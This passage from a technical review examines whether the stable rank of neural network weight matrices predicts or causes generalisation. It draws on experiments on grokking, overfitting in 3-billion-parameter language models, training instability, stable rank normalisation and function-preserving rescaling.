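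Training probably didn't erase these differences. Half of the networks had no weight decay, so their final weights were the full starting weights plus the learned changes. At the lower learning rate, weight decay would have left about 46% of the starting weights after 100 passes through CIFAR-10, assuming the learning rate stayed constant. So about half or more of the random starting matrix remained in 33 of the 44 networks, and almost none in the other 11. This supports Preen and Smith's suspicion, though the learned part could still have dominated the stable rank in some layers.

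The simplest check would be to compare only networks of the same shape. The published correlations mostly compare networks of different shapes, since only 66 of the 946 possible pairs have the same shape. The networks in those 66 pairs differ in learning rate, weight decay or both, so a correlation within one shape might reflect only the training recipe. Repeating each recipe with several random starts would help to show whether stable rank still predicts generalisation when the recipe is fixed.

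Another option is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities are related once a third is accounted for. If width had a correlation of 0.95 with stable rank and 0.75 with test accuracy, accounting for it would reduce the observed correlation between stable rank and accuracy from 0.73 to about 0.08. The two width correlations are invented, but they show that almost all of the observed correlation could come from width.

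Comparing networks of different widths requires adjusting their stable ranks. Dividing by width is too crude, because networks of the same width can have different average stable ranks before training. On CIFAR-10, going from two to eight layers of width 1,024 lowers this average from 334 to 275. On Volkert, the same change raises the average from 173 to 235, because the first layer is much smaller than the others. Dividing each layer's stable rank by its own value before training avoids this problem.

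Even that adjustment can overcorrect for width. In the power-law example, a layer with an alpha of 3 has 34% of its untrained stable rank at width 512 but only 17% at width 2,048. The spectrum has the same shape at both widths, so the wider network would look more concentrated simply because it is wider. It would be better to measure how stable rank changes with width in networks trained with the same recipe, then test whether a network's departure from that trend predicts its accuracy or its gap. The test should use network shapes that were not used to estimate the trend, with separate results for accuracy and the gap.

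### Other architectures, and activations

Coordinate networks map a position, such as the coordinates of a pixel, to the value there, such as its colour. For these networks, the layer where stable rank peaks is the best point to freeze for transfer, in which some trained layers stay fixed while the rest learn a new task. This compares layers within one network, so differences in size between networks don't affect it, but it also doesn't show that a network with a lower stable rank generalises better than another. The useful signal here is a high stable rank rather than a low one.

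A 2026 study of 52 ImageNet models found that a count of dimensions predicts accuracy across model families, but it measured the activations, which are the layers' outputs when the network processes data. Low-dimensional activations don't imply a weight matrix with a low stable rank. For example, a 512 × 512 identity matrix has a stable rank of 512, but its outputs have only one dimension if all its inputs lie on one line. Unlike stable rank, a count on activations also requires examples to run through the network.

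## Does stable rank show when a network in training begins to generalise or overfit?

Stable rank does not reliably show when a network begins to generalise or overfit. In small networks that suddenly begin to generalise, the weight matrices usually lose rank around the same time, but the steepest fall tends to come after test accuracy has risen. Stable rank can also fall by nearly half while test accuracy stays at 100%. In ten language models with 3 billion parameters, the stable rank of the output matrix did not separate the models that overfitted from those that did not, although a measure that also uses the matrix's inputs did.

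### Grokking

Some networks fit their training examples within a few hundred steps but get almost every test example wrong until thousands of steps later, when test accuracy jumps. Researchers call this grokking. It suits the question because they can compare the same network's stable rank before and after the jump, so differences in width or architecture can't produce the result. The usual task is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime. With the prime 97, 80 + 50 gives 33.

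*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reproduced grokking in a one-layer transformer on modular addition and in a 12-layer fully connected network on MNIST. In both, an entropy-based effective rank fell just as the loss on held-out examples dropped. In a separate experiment, a network that memorised random labels ended with a higher effective rank in its middle layers than one trained on the true labels. Yunis suggests that the network first memorises, and that weight decay then lowers the rank and pushes the network towards a solution that generalises.

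But the same thesis reports that effective rank fell during training in nearly every matrix of an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. None of these networks was chosen as an example of grokking, so a fall alone can't show when generalisation begins.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, examined the timing more closely by training 30 one-layer transformers on modular addition. Of these, 29 reached 95% test accuracy, at steps ranging from 6,500 to 21,000. All of them had fitted the training examples within 250 steps. If memorising caused the fall in rank, the rank would fall at about the same step in every run.

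The effective rank of the tracked matrix fell twice. By step 4,000, weight decay had shrunk the starting weights to 2% of their size, and this alone lowered the effective rank to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network went on to generalise. The second fall began when test accuracy averaged 34%, and in 28 of the 29 runs test accuracy had already passed 10% by then. The fall was steepest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, and the times of these two events had a correlation of 0.99 across runs.

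The second fall therefore gives no warning that a network is about to generalise, but it could still confirm without test data that one has begun to. After step 4,000, effective rank fell by about 60% in the transformers that generalised and by only 15–23% in seven that memorised without generalising. Such a check would require knowing how far the rank falls in comparable networks that only memorise.

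The evidence for stable rank itself is less encouraging. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a network with one hidden layer, which reached 95% test accuracy at about step 12,600. The stable rank of its first layer peaked around that time and then fell. The table gives approximate stable ranks, calculated from the average norms the paper reports and, for step 0, from the random-matrix formula.

| Step | Test accuracy | Effective rank | Stable rank |
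|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1% | 114.6 | 39 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 114.4 | 43 |
| 50,000 | 100% | 107.0 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 104.0 | 24 |

Stable rank was higher after the network had learned to generalise than before training, the opposite of the usual expectation. It then fell by 45% while test accuracy stayed the same.

Mehendale and Chopra attribute the late fall in stable rank to a detail of the AdamW optimiser. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a tiny constant, which prevents division by zero. Late in training, most gradients were smaller than this constant, so AdamW behaved like plain gradient descent with an enormous step size, and the strongest directions kept growing. When they continued three runs from step 20,000, the final stable rank was about 60 with the constant set to 10⁻⁶ and about 25 with it set to 10⁻⁹. Test accuracy stayed at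 100% in every run.

### A drop in 512 networks

Stable rank dropped much more in the five-layer networks in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*. With AdamW, the average stable rank of layers 2 to 5 fell to about 6 or 7 by step 4,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 150,000. The paper doesn't report when test accuracy rose, so we can't tell whether the networks began to generalise when stable rank fell.

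Similar networks suggest that test accuracy could have risen before or after step 4,000. With the same amount of weight decay per step, one group of fully connected networks trained by Mehendale and Chopra reached 95% test accuracy at about step 2,300, while their transformers took at least 6,500 steps. If accuracy rose after step 4,000 here, the average stable rank had already settled and did not reflect the change. If accuracy rose earlier, stable rank dropped while the starting weights were fading, which lowers rank whether or not the network generalises.

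Fourteen of the 512 networks fitted every training example but never got more than 3% of the test examples right. The other 498 averaged 97% test accuracy at the end of training. The most direct test would be to look at the stable ranks of the fourteen, but the paper doesn't report them separately. They can't all have stayed near the initial 256, because that alone would have contributed 7 to the overall average. Some must have fallen a good deal without the network learning to generalise.

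### An account based on linear networks

Tan and colleagues offer a theory of why the training loss falls quickly while the rank falls slowly. They study deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs, so the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix *A*, the product of the layers' weight matrices.

If the gap between the correct class's score and every other class's score grows by at least ν per unit of time on every training example, the loss shrinks at least as fast as *e*^(−ν*t*). Each further hundredfold reduction in the loss then takes at most 4.6/ν units of time.

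The second part concerns rank. The least costly way for *L* layers to produce a singular value *s* in the product is for each layer to contribute an equal factor, *s*^(1/*L*). This adds *s*^(2/*L*) to each layer's sum of squared weights. Weight decay on the layers is therefore equivalent to a penalty proportional to the sum of *s*^(2/*L*) over the singular values of *A*. With *p* = 2/*L* and a penalty of strength λ, each singular value changes at the rate

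(push from the data) − λ*p* · *s*^(*p* − 1)

When *p* is below 1, the second term is largest for small singular values. In a four-layer network, it is ten times as large for a singular value of 0.01 as for a singular value of 1. Directions with small singular values therefore disappear unless training on the data keeps strengthening them.

Under a further assumption about the shape of the loss near the end of training, this simplification follows a power law. In one case the theory allows, the remaining gap shrinks as 1/*t*², where *t* is the time since this phase began, so each hundredfold reduction takes nine times as long as the phase has already lasted. The network can therefore fit the training examples long before it becomes simple.

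Tan and colleagues assume the power law's main ingredient instead of deriving it. Their two conditions also can't both hold forever, because score gaps can grow without limit only if the weights do too, and the second part of their account assumes that the weights converge. The account makes more sense if the gaps grow only for a limited period.

This explanation also fits a fall in ordinary or effective rank better than a fall in stable rank, because the penalty acts most strongly on small singular values, which hardly affect stable rank. It describes the product of the layers, not the separate weight matrices that programs such as WeightWatcher measure.

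Tan and colleagues connect low stable rank with generalisation by proving a bound that contains a number whose exponent is the stable rank divided by η², where η is the error allowed in approximating the output matrix. If that number is 4, η is 0.5, there are 5,000 training examples and the loss can't exceed 1, the main term is about 0.27 for a stable rank of 1. For a stable rank of 2 it is 4.3, more than the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative for nearly any measured stable rank.

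In experiments with ReLU networks on modular addition, stable rank fell late in training at five strengths of weight decay. The researchers describe this as qualitative support, but they don't compare the fall with how stable rank changes in networks that memorise and never generalise.

### Ten language models

Shehper and Vaswani tested stable rank as a sign of overfitting in much larger models. They trained ten language models with 3 billion parameters, five with Adam and five with Muon. Each model processed 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from a dataset of 200 million, 400 million, 800 million, 1.6 billion or 100 billion tokens. They held out a tenth of each dataset, so the models with the smallest dataset went through their training data about 11 times, while those with the largest did not repeat any.

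Overfitting began when the loss on held-out text reached its minimum and started to rise. This happened on the two smallest datasets with Adam and on the three smallest with Muon.

Shehper and Vaswani measured the unembedding matrix, the last matrix in the model, which turns 4,096 internal numbers into a score for each of 128,256 possible next tokens. Its stable rank was about 15 to 20, compared with about 2,950 for an untrained Gaussian matrix of this shape, so training had greatly reduced it in all ten models. Stable rank did not, however, distinguish the models that overfitted from the others. Effective rank separated them in models trained with Muon, but only slightly in those trained with Adam.

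### Adding the inputs

The log-alignment ratio did better. For a matrix *W* with *n* input dimensions and a batch of inputs *X*, it is

LAR = log_*n* ( size of *WX* / (size of *W* × size of *X*) )

where "size" is the root mean square of the entries. A model already computes *WX* during training, so the measure takes little extra work.

To see what it measures, divide the inputs into parts along the matrix's singular directions. Let *pᵢ* be direction *i*'s share of the sum of squared singular values, and *qᵢ* its share of the inputs' total squared length. The matrix multiplies the part of each input along direction *i* by σᵢ, so the total squared length of the outputs is the sum of σᵢ² times the squared length of the inputs along that direction. Dividing by the squared Frobenius norm and by the inputs' total squared length leaves Σ *pᵢqᵢ*. Using averages over entries instead of totals adds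 a factor of *n*², and taking the logarithm of the square root gives

LAR = 1 + ½ log_*n* (Σ *pᵢqᵢ*)

The sum is one divided by the noise sensitivity from the compression argument, calculated for the whole batch. It is large when the inputs lie along the directions that the matrix stretches most. Stable rank, by contrast, is 1/*p*₁.

A matrix with singular values 4 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.06 whatever the inputs. Its log-alignment ratio is 0.96 if the inputs all lie along the direction with singular value 4, 0.5 if they are spread evenly over the two directions, and −1.04 if they all lie along the direction with singular value 1. Before training, inputs and weights are unrelated, so the ratio is about 0.5 for a matrix of any size.

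In the language models trained on 100 billion tokens, the ratio rose to a peak of 0.676 with Adam and 0.688 with Muon, then declined slowly. The table shows its approximate decline after step 1,000, calculated by adding up the slopes that Shehper and Vaswani report for successive periods. An asterisk marks the models that overfitted.

| Tokens in the dataset | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.009 | 0.020 |
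| 1.6 billion | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| 800 million | 0.016 | 0.042* |
| 400 million | 0.032* | 0.085* |
| 200 million | 0.070* | 0.124* |

These are logarithms, so the changes are larger than they look. A decline of 0.070 means that Σ *pᵢqᵢ* fell to less than a third of its earlier value.

Most of the signal came from the top direction, whose singular value was about three times the next largest. With Adam, *p*₁ grew in all five models, including those that overfitted, so their stable ranks fell. Treating that fall as a good sign would have suggested that all five were improving. The inputs' share along the top direction, *q*₁, levelled off at around 0.04 in the healthy models but fell steadily in the overfitting ones.

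With Muon, overfitting affected both *p*₁ and *q*₁. Stable rank is 1/*p*₁, so it must reflect some of the overfitting. This seems to conflict with the finding that stable rank doesn't distinguish the models, but the effect is small. A rise in stable rank from 15 to 20, the whole reported range, would lower the log-alignment ratio by only about 0.017, compared with the decline of 0.124 on the smallest dataset.

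Shehper and Vaswani also measured the ratio on 12 grokking tasks with small transformers. The models that generalised ended with ratios above 0.65, and those on the four tasks where the model never generalised ended at or below 0.65. If the weights and the inputs are spread evenly over the same *k* directions, then Σ *pᵢqᵢ* = 1/*k*, and with 128 input dimensions a ratio of 0.65 corresponds to about 30 directions. But the ratio rose after memorisation on all 12 tasks, so a rise alone didn't show that a model would generalise.

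Using the ratio to detect overfitting in practice would be harder than the table suggests. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the ratio fell faster in the healthy Muon model trained on 100 billion tokens than in either Adam model that later overfitted, so no single rate of decline separates healthy models from overfitting ones. Shehper and Vaswani get their closest match to the generalisation gap by subtracting each model's ratio from that of the model trained on 100 billion tokens, but someone with that much data would have little reason to train on the smaller set. They suggest watching for an accelerating decline instead, but leave this to future work.

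The ratio also depends on the model's design. It peaked at only about 0.56 when the input and output layers shared their weights. It doesn't track model quality in general. Keeping the learning rate constant after the warm-up raised the final loss from 1.75 to 1.80 without noticeably changing the ratio.

The main results concern one matrix per model, although the ratio also diverged around the time of overfitting in some attention output matrices. These results are also correlations, and Shehper and Vaswani did not test whether keeping the weights and inputs concentrated would prevent overfitting.

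### When falling stable rank means that training is failing

A sudden fall in stable rank can also come before a breakdown in training. Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, studied a language model with 5 million parameters whose gradients exploded during training and ruined the model. The average stable rank of its early layers dropped sharply around step 20,000, before the explosion.

Ren and colleagues explain this with two conditions, low stable rank and alignment between layers. At a fixed Frobenius norm, a lower stable rank means a higher spectral norm, so the layer can amplify small changes more. Layers are aligned when the direction each one amplifies most feeds into the direction the next one amplifies most. Suppose each of *L* layers can amplify a change by a factor of at least *M*, and the overlap between these directions is at least *a*, where 1 is perfect alignment. They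 conclude that the whole network can then amplify a change by a factor of at least (*aM*)^*L*/*a*. With 12 layers and an overlap of 0.9, raising *M* from 1.05 to 1.48 increases this minimum from 0.56 to about 35.

The argument is incomplete for attention and feed-forward layers, because the paper proves only that low stable rank raises an *upper* limit on the amplification, and the formula needs a lower limit. The formula can also fail with three or more layers, because changes along weaker directions can cancel those along the strongest. For example, if the overlaps are 0.71 and the middle layer amplifies two directions by *M* and 0.99*M*, the true amplification can be as little as 1% of the claimed minimum. The formula is more accurate when one direction dominates each layer, and in the paper's experiment it closely tracked the growth of the gradients.

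The stronger evidence comes from an intervention using an optimiser called MSign. Every 100 steps or so, MSign makes all the nonzero singular values of selected matrices equal and then restores the Frobenius norm, which raises stable rank to its maximum. Ordinary training failed on all four models tested, which had 5 million to 3 billion parameters, while training with MSign remained stable. Applying MSign to only the attention layers was enough to prevent the failures, but applying it to only the feed-forward layers was not.

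The size of the stable rank doesn't show which kind of fall is happening, since it was only 6 or 7 in the five-layer networks that learned modular addition and 15 to 20 in the healthy 3-billion-parameter models. Gradients and training loss, which also need no held-out data, are a more direct check on whether training is failing.

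## Does changing stable rank change generalisation?

Lowering stable rank during training has improved several image classifiers. In the clearest example, however, the gain over ordinary training was only 0.8 percentage points, and it disappeared when the learning rate changed. Networks can also generalise while every layer keeps its maximum stable rank, and the stable rank of a ReLU network's layers can be changed drastically without changing any of its predictions.

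Most of the correlations so far come from comparing networks with different widths or training recipes, which can affect both stable rank and generalisation. An intervention changes stable rank directly and keeps the rest of the recipe fixed, so other differences in the recipe can't explain the result.

Changing a matrix's stable rank also changes its Frobenius norm, its spectral norm or both, so an experiment has to show which norm, if either, stayed fixed. The change might also make the network fit its training examples less well, which can shrink the generalisation gap without lowering the test error.

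### Capping stable rank during training

Sanyal and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind. Their method, stable rank normalisation, replaces a weight matrix with the closest matrix in Frobenius norm that has a chosen stable rank *r*. The version they use for networks also keeps the largest singular value σ₁ fixed.

With σ₁ fixed, the squares of the other singular values must add up to (*r* − 1)σ₁². If we treat those other values as the coordinates of a point, the new point has to lie on a sphere of radius σ₁√(*r* − 1). The closest point on a sphere is always on the straight line to its centre, so the solution multiplies all the other singular values by the same factor:

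factor = σ₁√(*r* − 1) / (Frobenius norm of the matrix without its top direction)

The earlier matrix has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 and a stable rank of 1.375. To lower the stable rank to 1.2 while keeping the largest singular value at 4, the squares of the other three must add up to 3.2 instead of 6. Multiplying those three by √(3.2/6), or about 0.73, gives new singular values of 4, 1.46, 0.73 and 0.73.

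Sanyal and colleagues compare three ways to lower the stable rank of the 3 × 3 identity matrix from 3 to 2:

| Method | New singular values | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one direction | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Keep the top value and shrink the rest | 1, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Let the top value grow as well | 1.21, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.29 |

The last method gives the closest possible matrix, but it raises the spectral norm by 21%. They therefore use the second method in networks, and apply it to each layer at every training step:

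1. Estimate σ₁ and its directions with one round of power iteration.
2. Divide the matrix by σ₁, so that its spectral norm is about 1.
3. If the stable rank is above *r*, shrink everything outside the top direction by the factor above.
4. Run the network with the resulting matrix, and use the gradient to update the stored weights.

The limit *r* is a fraction *c* of the matrix's smaller dimension, usually 0.3 or 0.5 for classifiers. It is a cap, so it doesn't affect layers whose stable rank is already lower. For example, an untrained square Gaussian matrix has a stable rank of a quarter of its width, which is below both caps. A 3 × 3 convolutional layer with equal numbers of input and output channels, with its kernel reshaped into a matrix, starts with a stable rank of about 0.56 of its smaller dimension, so a cap of 0.3 cuts it roughly in half. Sanyal and colleagues describe this cap as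 reducing stable rank to 30% of its original value, which overstates the change for such layers.

### Was the spectral norm controlled separately?

Sanyal and colleagues also trained networks with steps 1 and 2 but without the cap on stable rank, which is the spectral normalisation method of Miyato and colleagues. Both versions have spectral norms of about 1, so the cap accounts for the difference between them.

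When σ₁ is 1, the stable rank equals the squared Frobenius norm, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a lower stable rank from that of smaller weights outside the top singular direction. Most of the networks also use batch normalisation, whose learned factors can amplify a layer's output, so fixing the spectral norm of each weight matrix doesn't fix how strongly the whole network responds to its input.

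### Accuracy and the generalisation gap

The experiments used five image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with five random starts each. ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, reached 72.4% test accuracy with ordinary training, 71.5% with spectral normalisation alone and 73.2% when the stable rank cap was added to spectral normalisation. Just over half of the cap's 1.7-point gain recovered accuracy lost to spectral normalisation. The cap also gave higher accuracy than either alternative in the other networks, except that on AlexNet a cap of 0.5 did about as well as spectral normalisation alone.

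These figures are test accuracies after a fixed amount of training. A better way to compare generalisation gaps is to stop training each network when it first reaches the same training accuracy, which was 99% for every network except AlexNet. The networks with capped stable rank again had higher test accuracy, so their generalisation gaps were smaller. This is good evidence that the cap can improve generalisation, rather than just change the speed of training.

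The advantage did not carry over to a lower learning rate. The table gives ResNet-110's test accuracy at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

| Training method | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.2% | 70.4% |
| Spectral normalisation | 69.0% | 71.35% |
| Stable rank cap of 0.5 | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Stable rank cap of 0.3 | 69.3% | 70.6% |

Without weight decay, the differences were within the reported uncertainty. With weight decay, spectral normalisation alone did best, and adding the cap lowered accuracy by about 0.75 points.

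A smaller generalisation gap does not always come with lower test error. When Sanyal and colleagues trained AlexNet at a learning rate of 0.1, the gap kept shrinking as they tightened the cap on stable rank, but test error was lowest at a cap of 0.5 and rose below that. In another experiment, AlexNet with a cap of 0.3 never got more than 55% of its training examples right. A tight cap can therefore keep reducing the gap by making the network worse at its task.

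Sanyal and colleagues also report that their method lowers several complexity measures from generalisation theory. Two of these contain a product of spectral norms and a ratio that falls as stable rank falls if the spectral norm is fixed, so the method lowers them almost automatically. A third measure, which uses the network's sensitivity on actual images and doesn't contain stable rank, also fell. This result is more informative, but it is still an indirect sign of generalisation.

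### Random labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested how easily a network memorises by training WideResNet-28-10, a wide 28-layer network, on CIFAR-100 images with random labels for 50 passes through the data. Its test error is about 99% whatever the method, because the labels are unrelated to the images.

| Training method | Training error | Approximate generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2% | 98 points |
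| Spectral normalisation | 17.2% | 82 points |
| Stable rank cap of 0.3 | 29.0% | 70 points |

The cap reduced memorisation more than spectral normalisation alone did, but spectral normalisation accounts for more than half of the total effect. The gap between training and test error is smaller only because training error is higher. Because training ran for a fixed number of passes, it is also unclear whether the network was unable to memorise the labels or just needed longer. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that stopping after a fixed time resembles early stopping, which strongly limits memorisation of random labels on its own.

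Georgiev and colleagues trained networks of width 750 on 1,000 MNIST images while controlling the stable rank, with ten training runs at each value. Lower stable rank made it harder to fit both correct and shuffled labels. The effect appeared when the stable rank was between 10% and 17% of that of an untrained Gaussian matrix, or about 19 to 32. Shuffled labels were harder to fit throughout, so there may be a range where a network can still learn the correct labels but not memorise wrong ones, though restricting stable rank too tightly hinders both.

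### Generative networks

In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator memorises the real images, its feedback to the generator is poor. Sanyal and colleagues therefore capped the stable rank of the discriminator's weight matrices.

They scored the images with two standard measures. The Inception score is higher when the images are varied and easy to recognise, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) is lower when their statistics are closer to those of real images.

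| Dataset and type of network | Method | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no class labels | Spectral normalisation | 8.22 | 20.67 |
| | Cap of 0.7 | 8.53 | 19.83 |
| | Cap of 0.5 | 8.33 | 19.57 |
| CIFAR-10, with class labels | Spectral normalisation | 8.71 | 16.04 |
| | Cap of 0.7 | 8.93 | 15.92 |
| | Cap of 0.5 | 8.76 | 16.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Spectral normalisation | 9.04 | 23.2 |
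| | Stable rank cap | 8.85 | 19.55 |

The cap usually helped, but it worsened one score on CIFAR-100, and a cap of 0.5 worsened the FID on CIFAR-10 with class labels. The first row comes from Miyato and colleagues' paper, so small differences in set-up could explain part of the first comparison.

Sanyal and colleagues also used a score designed to be harder to improve by memorising. They trained a new network to distinguish generated images from real test images and used its loss as the score. The loss rose from 10.69 to 11.97 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.36 to 0.64 on a dataset of celebrity faces, so the generated images were harder to tell apart from real ones.

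To see how the cap affected the discriminator, they took 2,000 pairs of images, each with one real and one generated image, and divided the difference between the discriminator's outputs by the distance between the images. Lower caps made this ratio smaller. At a cap of 0.1 it fell towards zero because the discriminator could no longer distinguish real images from generated ones, and the Inception score dropped sharply. These results are about image quality, so they support using the cap in practice more than they support the claim that stable rank predicts a classifier's generalisation gap.

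### Starting from a chosen stable rank

One can also set stable rank at the start and then train normally, instead of controlling it throughout training. Georgiev and colleagues choose the largest singular value, draw the others at random and rescale those to give the desired stable rank. If any rescaled value exceeds the chosen largest value, they draw again. They then build the weight matrix from these singular values, a random set of perpendicular input directions and a random set of perpendicular output directions.

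One study trained 100 three-layer networks of width 750 on MNIST for each of a range of initial stable ranks. After one pass through the data, test accuracy was highest for networks with an initial stable rank of about 10, compared with a stable rank of about 188 for a 750 × 750 Gaussian matrix. These networks also did somewhat better than networks trained with a penalty on the absolute or squared weights.

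One pass is very little training, so the result may show which networks learn fastest rather than which generalise best in the end. Signal size could also explain part of the result. At a fixed spectral norm, lowering the starting stable rank from 188 to 10 makes each layer's output about 4.3 times shorter on average, so the best starting stable rank may be the one that gives a convenient signal size.

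Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tried more extreme starting points. They trained ten networks at each of 41 settings of the initial singular values, ranging from all equal to values that make the matrix nearly rank one. The networks that started closest to rank one failed to generalise, while those that started between an ordinary random matrix and equal singular values succeeded. Signal size may again be the reason. A rank-one 512 × 512 matrix with a largest singular value of 1 preserves, on average, only 1/512 of the squared length of a random input, so almost none of it remains after six such layers.

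Georgiev and colleagues use linear regression to illustrate a more basic reason not to expect one best stable rank. In this setting, the data determine the best weight matrix and therefore its stable rank. If the inputs are three perpendicular vectors and the task is to return them unchanged, the best matrix is the identity, which has a stable rank of 3. Forcing the stable rank below 3 would cause errors on this task.

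### Weight decay as an intervention

Weight decay lowers rank without setting an explicit limit on it. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis reports that weight decay makes effective rank fall further in practical networks. In the grokking experiments, low-rank weights and the late jump in test performance appeared only with enough weight decay.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment that caps stable rank directly. Weight decay also shrinks the norms and erases the initial values of the weights, and either effect could help a network generalise while the rank falls as a side effect. In addition, Yunis measured effective rank rather than stable rank.

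Experiments by Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori showed that lowering the rank with stronger weight decay doesn't always produce a better network. In AlexNet experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, weight decay slightly lowered test error but widened the generalisation gap.

### Putting random weights back into one layer

Mason-Williams and colleagues also tried to change the weights without changing the network's behaviour. They trained 100 fully connected networks on MNIST, each with five hidden layers of width 512, and reached an average test accuracy of 96.8%. They then changed one layer at a time, either restoring its weights from before training or drawing new random weights from the same distribution.

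| Layer | Test accuracy, starting weights restored | Predictions unchanged after restoring | Test accuracy, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% | 57% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 92% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 96% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 97% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 96% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 89.9% | 91% | 10.0% |

Layer 4 gives the clearest comparison. The restored and the new weights are both random 512 × 512 matrices, so by the random-matrix formula both have a stable rank of about 128. But the network gets 95.4% of test images right with the restored weights and 9.5%, no better than guessing, with the new ones. Stable rank can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't measure how a layer's directions align with those of neighbouring layers.

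The later layers seem to depend on which neurons the starting weights switch on. When Mason-Williams and colleagues gave the new random weights the same signs as the starting weights, accuracy partly recovered. A measure of how often neurons' on/off states differed from the original had a Spearman correlation of −0.78 with accuracy. Like the log-alignment ratio, this measure requires data.

The experiment only roughly preserves the network's function. Restoring layer 4 changes about 3% of predictions and raises the average loss by 0.32, so the network's confidence changes considerably even where its predictions stay the same.

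Across the altered networks, stable rank had almost no correlation with test accuracy. This is unsurprising because large random matrices of the same shape have nearly the same stable rank. The result shows that stable rank can't identify a damaged layer, but it provides little evidence about whether stable rank can predict which intact networks generalise better.

Larger models often tolerate even new random weights. GPT2-Large correctly predicts 43.9% of the next tokens in a standard text collection. When Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced the combined query, key and value matrix of one attention layer with random weights, accuracy still averaged 43.6%. A random matrix of that shape, 1,280 × 3,840, has a stable rank of about 514, while the geometric mean of stable rank across the model's layers is about 51. The model has skip connections, so one random layer among many does limited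 damage.

In some of the larger models, including a vision transformer, GPT2-Large and the language model Pythia-1B, such scores correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy. But the scores of high- and low-accuracy models overlapped, and straight-line fits explained almost none of the variation. These comparisons also pool layers with different shapes and roles, which could produce a correlation even if stable rank has no link to quality.

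### Training with frozen singular values

Another experiment in the same paper keeps the singular values fixed throughout training. Mason-Williams and colleagues split each weight matrix into three factors: its output directions, singular values and input directions. Every singular value starts at 1, so stable rank starts at its maximum, which is 10 in the last layer and 512 in the others. They then train some factors and freeze the others. The table gives averages over ten networks after 30 passes through MNIST.

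| What training can change | Test accuracy | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% | Falls the most |
| Output directions only | 93.2% | Stays at the maximum |
| Input directions only | 94.9% | Stays at the maximum |
| Both sets of directions | 95.5% | Stays at the maximum |
| Singular values and output directions | 96.5% | Falls |
| Singular values and input directions | 97.4% | Falls |
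| Everything | 97.5% | Falls |

A network can therefore generalise well without any fall in stable rank. Conversely, the networks in the first row had the lowest final stable rank but were by far the least accurate. They had learned little because their directions were stuck at random values.

Training the singular values removes about half of the test errors, although Mason-Williams and colleagues describe the benefit as marginal because it adds only two or three percentage points of accuracy. Training them along with the output directions, rather than the output directions alone, lowers the test error from 6.8% to 3.5%. With the input directions, the error falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. Stable rank falls in both cases, but the network also has more freedom to fit the data, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The results show that a network can be fairly accurate on an easy task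 without low stable rank, but they don't show that the singular values are unimportant.

### Changing stable rank without changing the function

A ReLU network with only two hidden neurons and no bias terms gives an exact counterexample. Both of its weight matrices are the 2 × 2 identity, so each has a stable rank of 2. The weights going into the first hidden neuron are then multiplied by 10, and the weights coming out of it are divided by 10.

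| | First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values before | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Stable rank before | 2 | 2 |
| Singular values after | 10, 1 | 1, 0.1 |
| Stable rank after | 1.01 | 1.01 |

For the input (3, 2), the hidden neurons used to output 3 and 2 and now output 30 and 2. The second matrix turns the 30 back into 3, so the network still outputs (3, 2). The same happens for every input, because the ReLU of ten times a number is ten times its ReLU. Training error, test error and the gap between them stay the same, while both stable ranks fall almost to their minimum.

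Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change its stable rank. Mason-Williams and colleagues use this kind of rescaling to prove that several other measures can take almost any value in networks with identical outputs, and they note that their theorem doesn't cover stable rank. But rescaling single neurons by suitable factors can push the stable rank of every layer towards 1 in nearly any ReLU network without normalisation, while leaving the outputs unchanged.

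The counterexample is consistent with the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, which also contains the spectral norms. The product of these norms rises from 1 to 10 while the sum of the stable ranks falls from 4 to 2.02, so the main part of the complexity term becomes about seven times as large. The example shows that stable rank by itself is not a measure of generalisation.

### Does it matter if training never produces such weights?

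One reply is that ordinary training doesn't produce weights like these. Weight decay works against them, since the rescaling raises the sum of squared weights from 4 to 102. Without decay, gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference between the squared lengths of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights constant, so neurons that start roughly balanced stay roughly balanced. One could also undo the rescaling before measuring stable rank, by scaling every neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length.

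This is a good defence of a correlation, because stable rank could predict generalisation among normally trained networks even if altering it artificially doesn't change how well they generalise. In the same way, an untouched thermometer is a good guide to the weather, even though warming it in your hand doesn't change the weather.

The reply fails for claims that are meant to hold for all weights. A low stable rank can't guarantee a small generalisation gap, because one can give a network that has memorised random labels a low stable rank without changing its outputs. Lowering stable rank also isn't enough to improve generalisation, since the rescaling lowers it with no improvement. This is compatible with the gains that Sanyal and colleagues found, because capping stable rank during training changes which function the network learns. The restriction on learning would then cause those gains,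 and how much it helps depends on the architecture, the learning rate and how tight the cap is.

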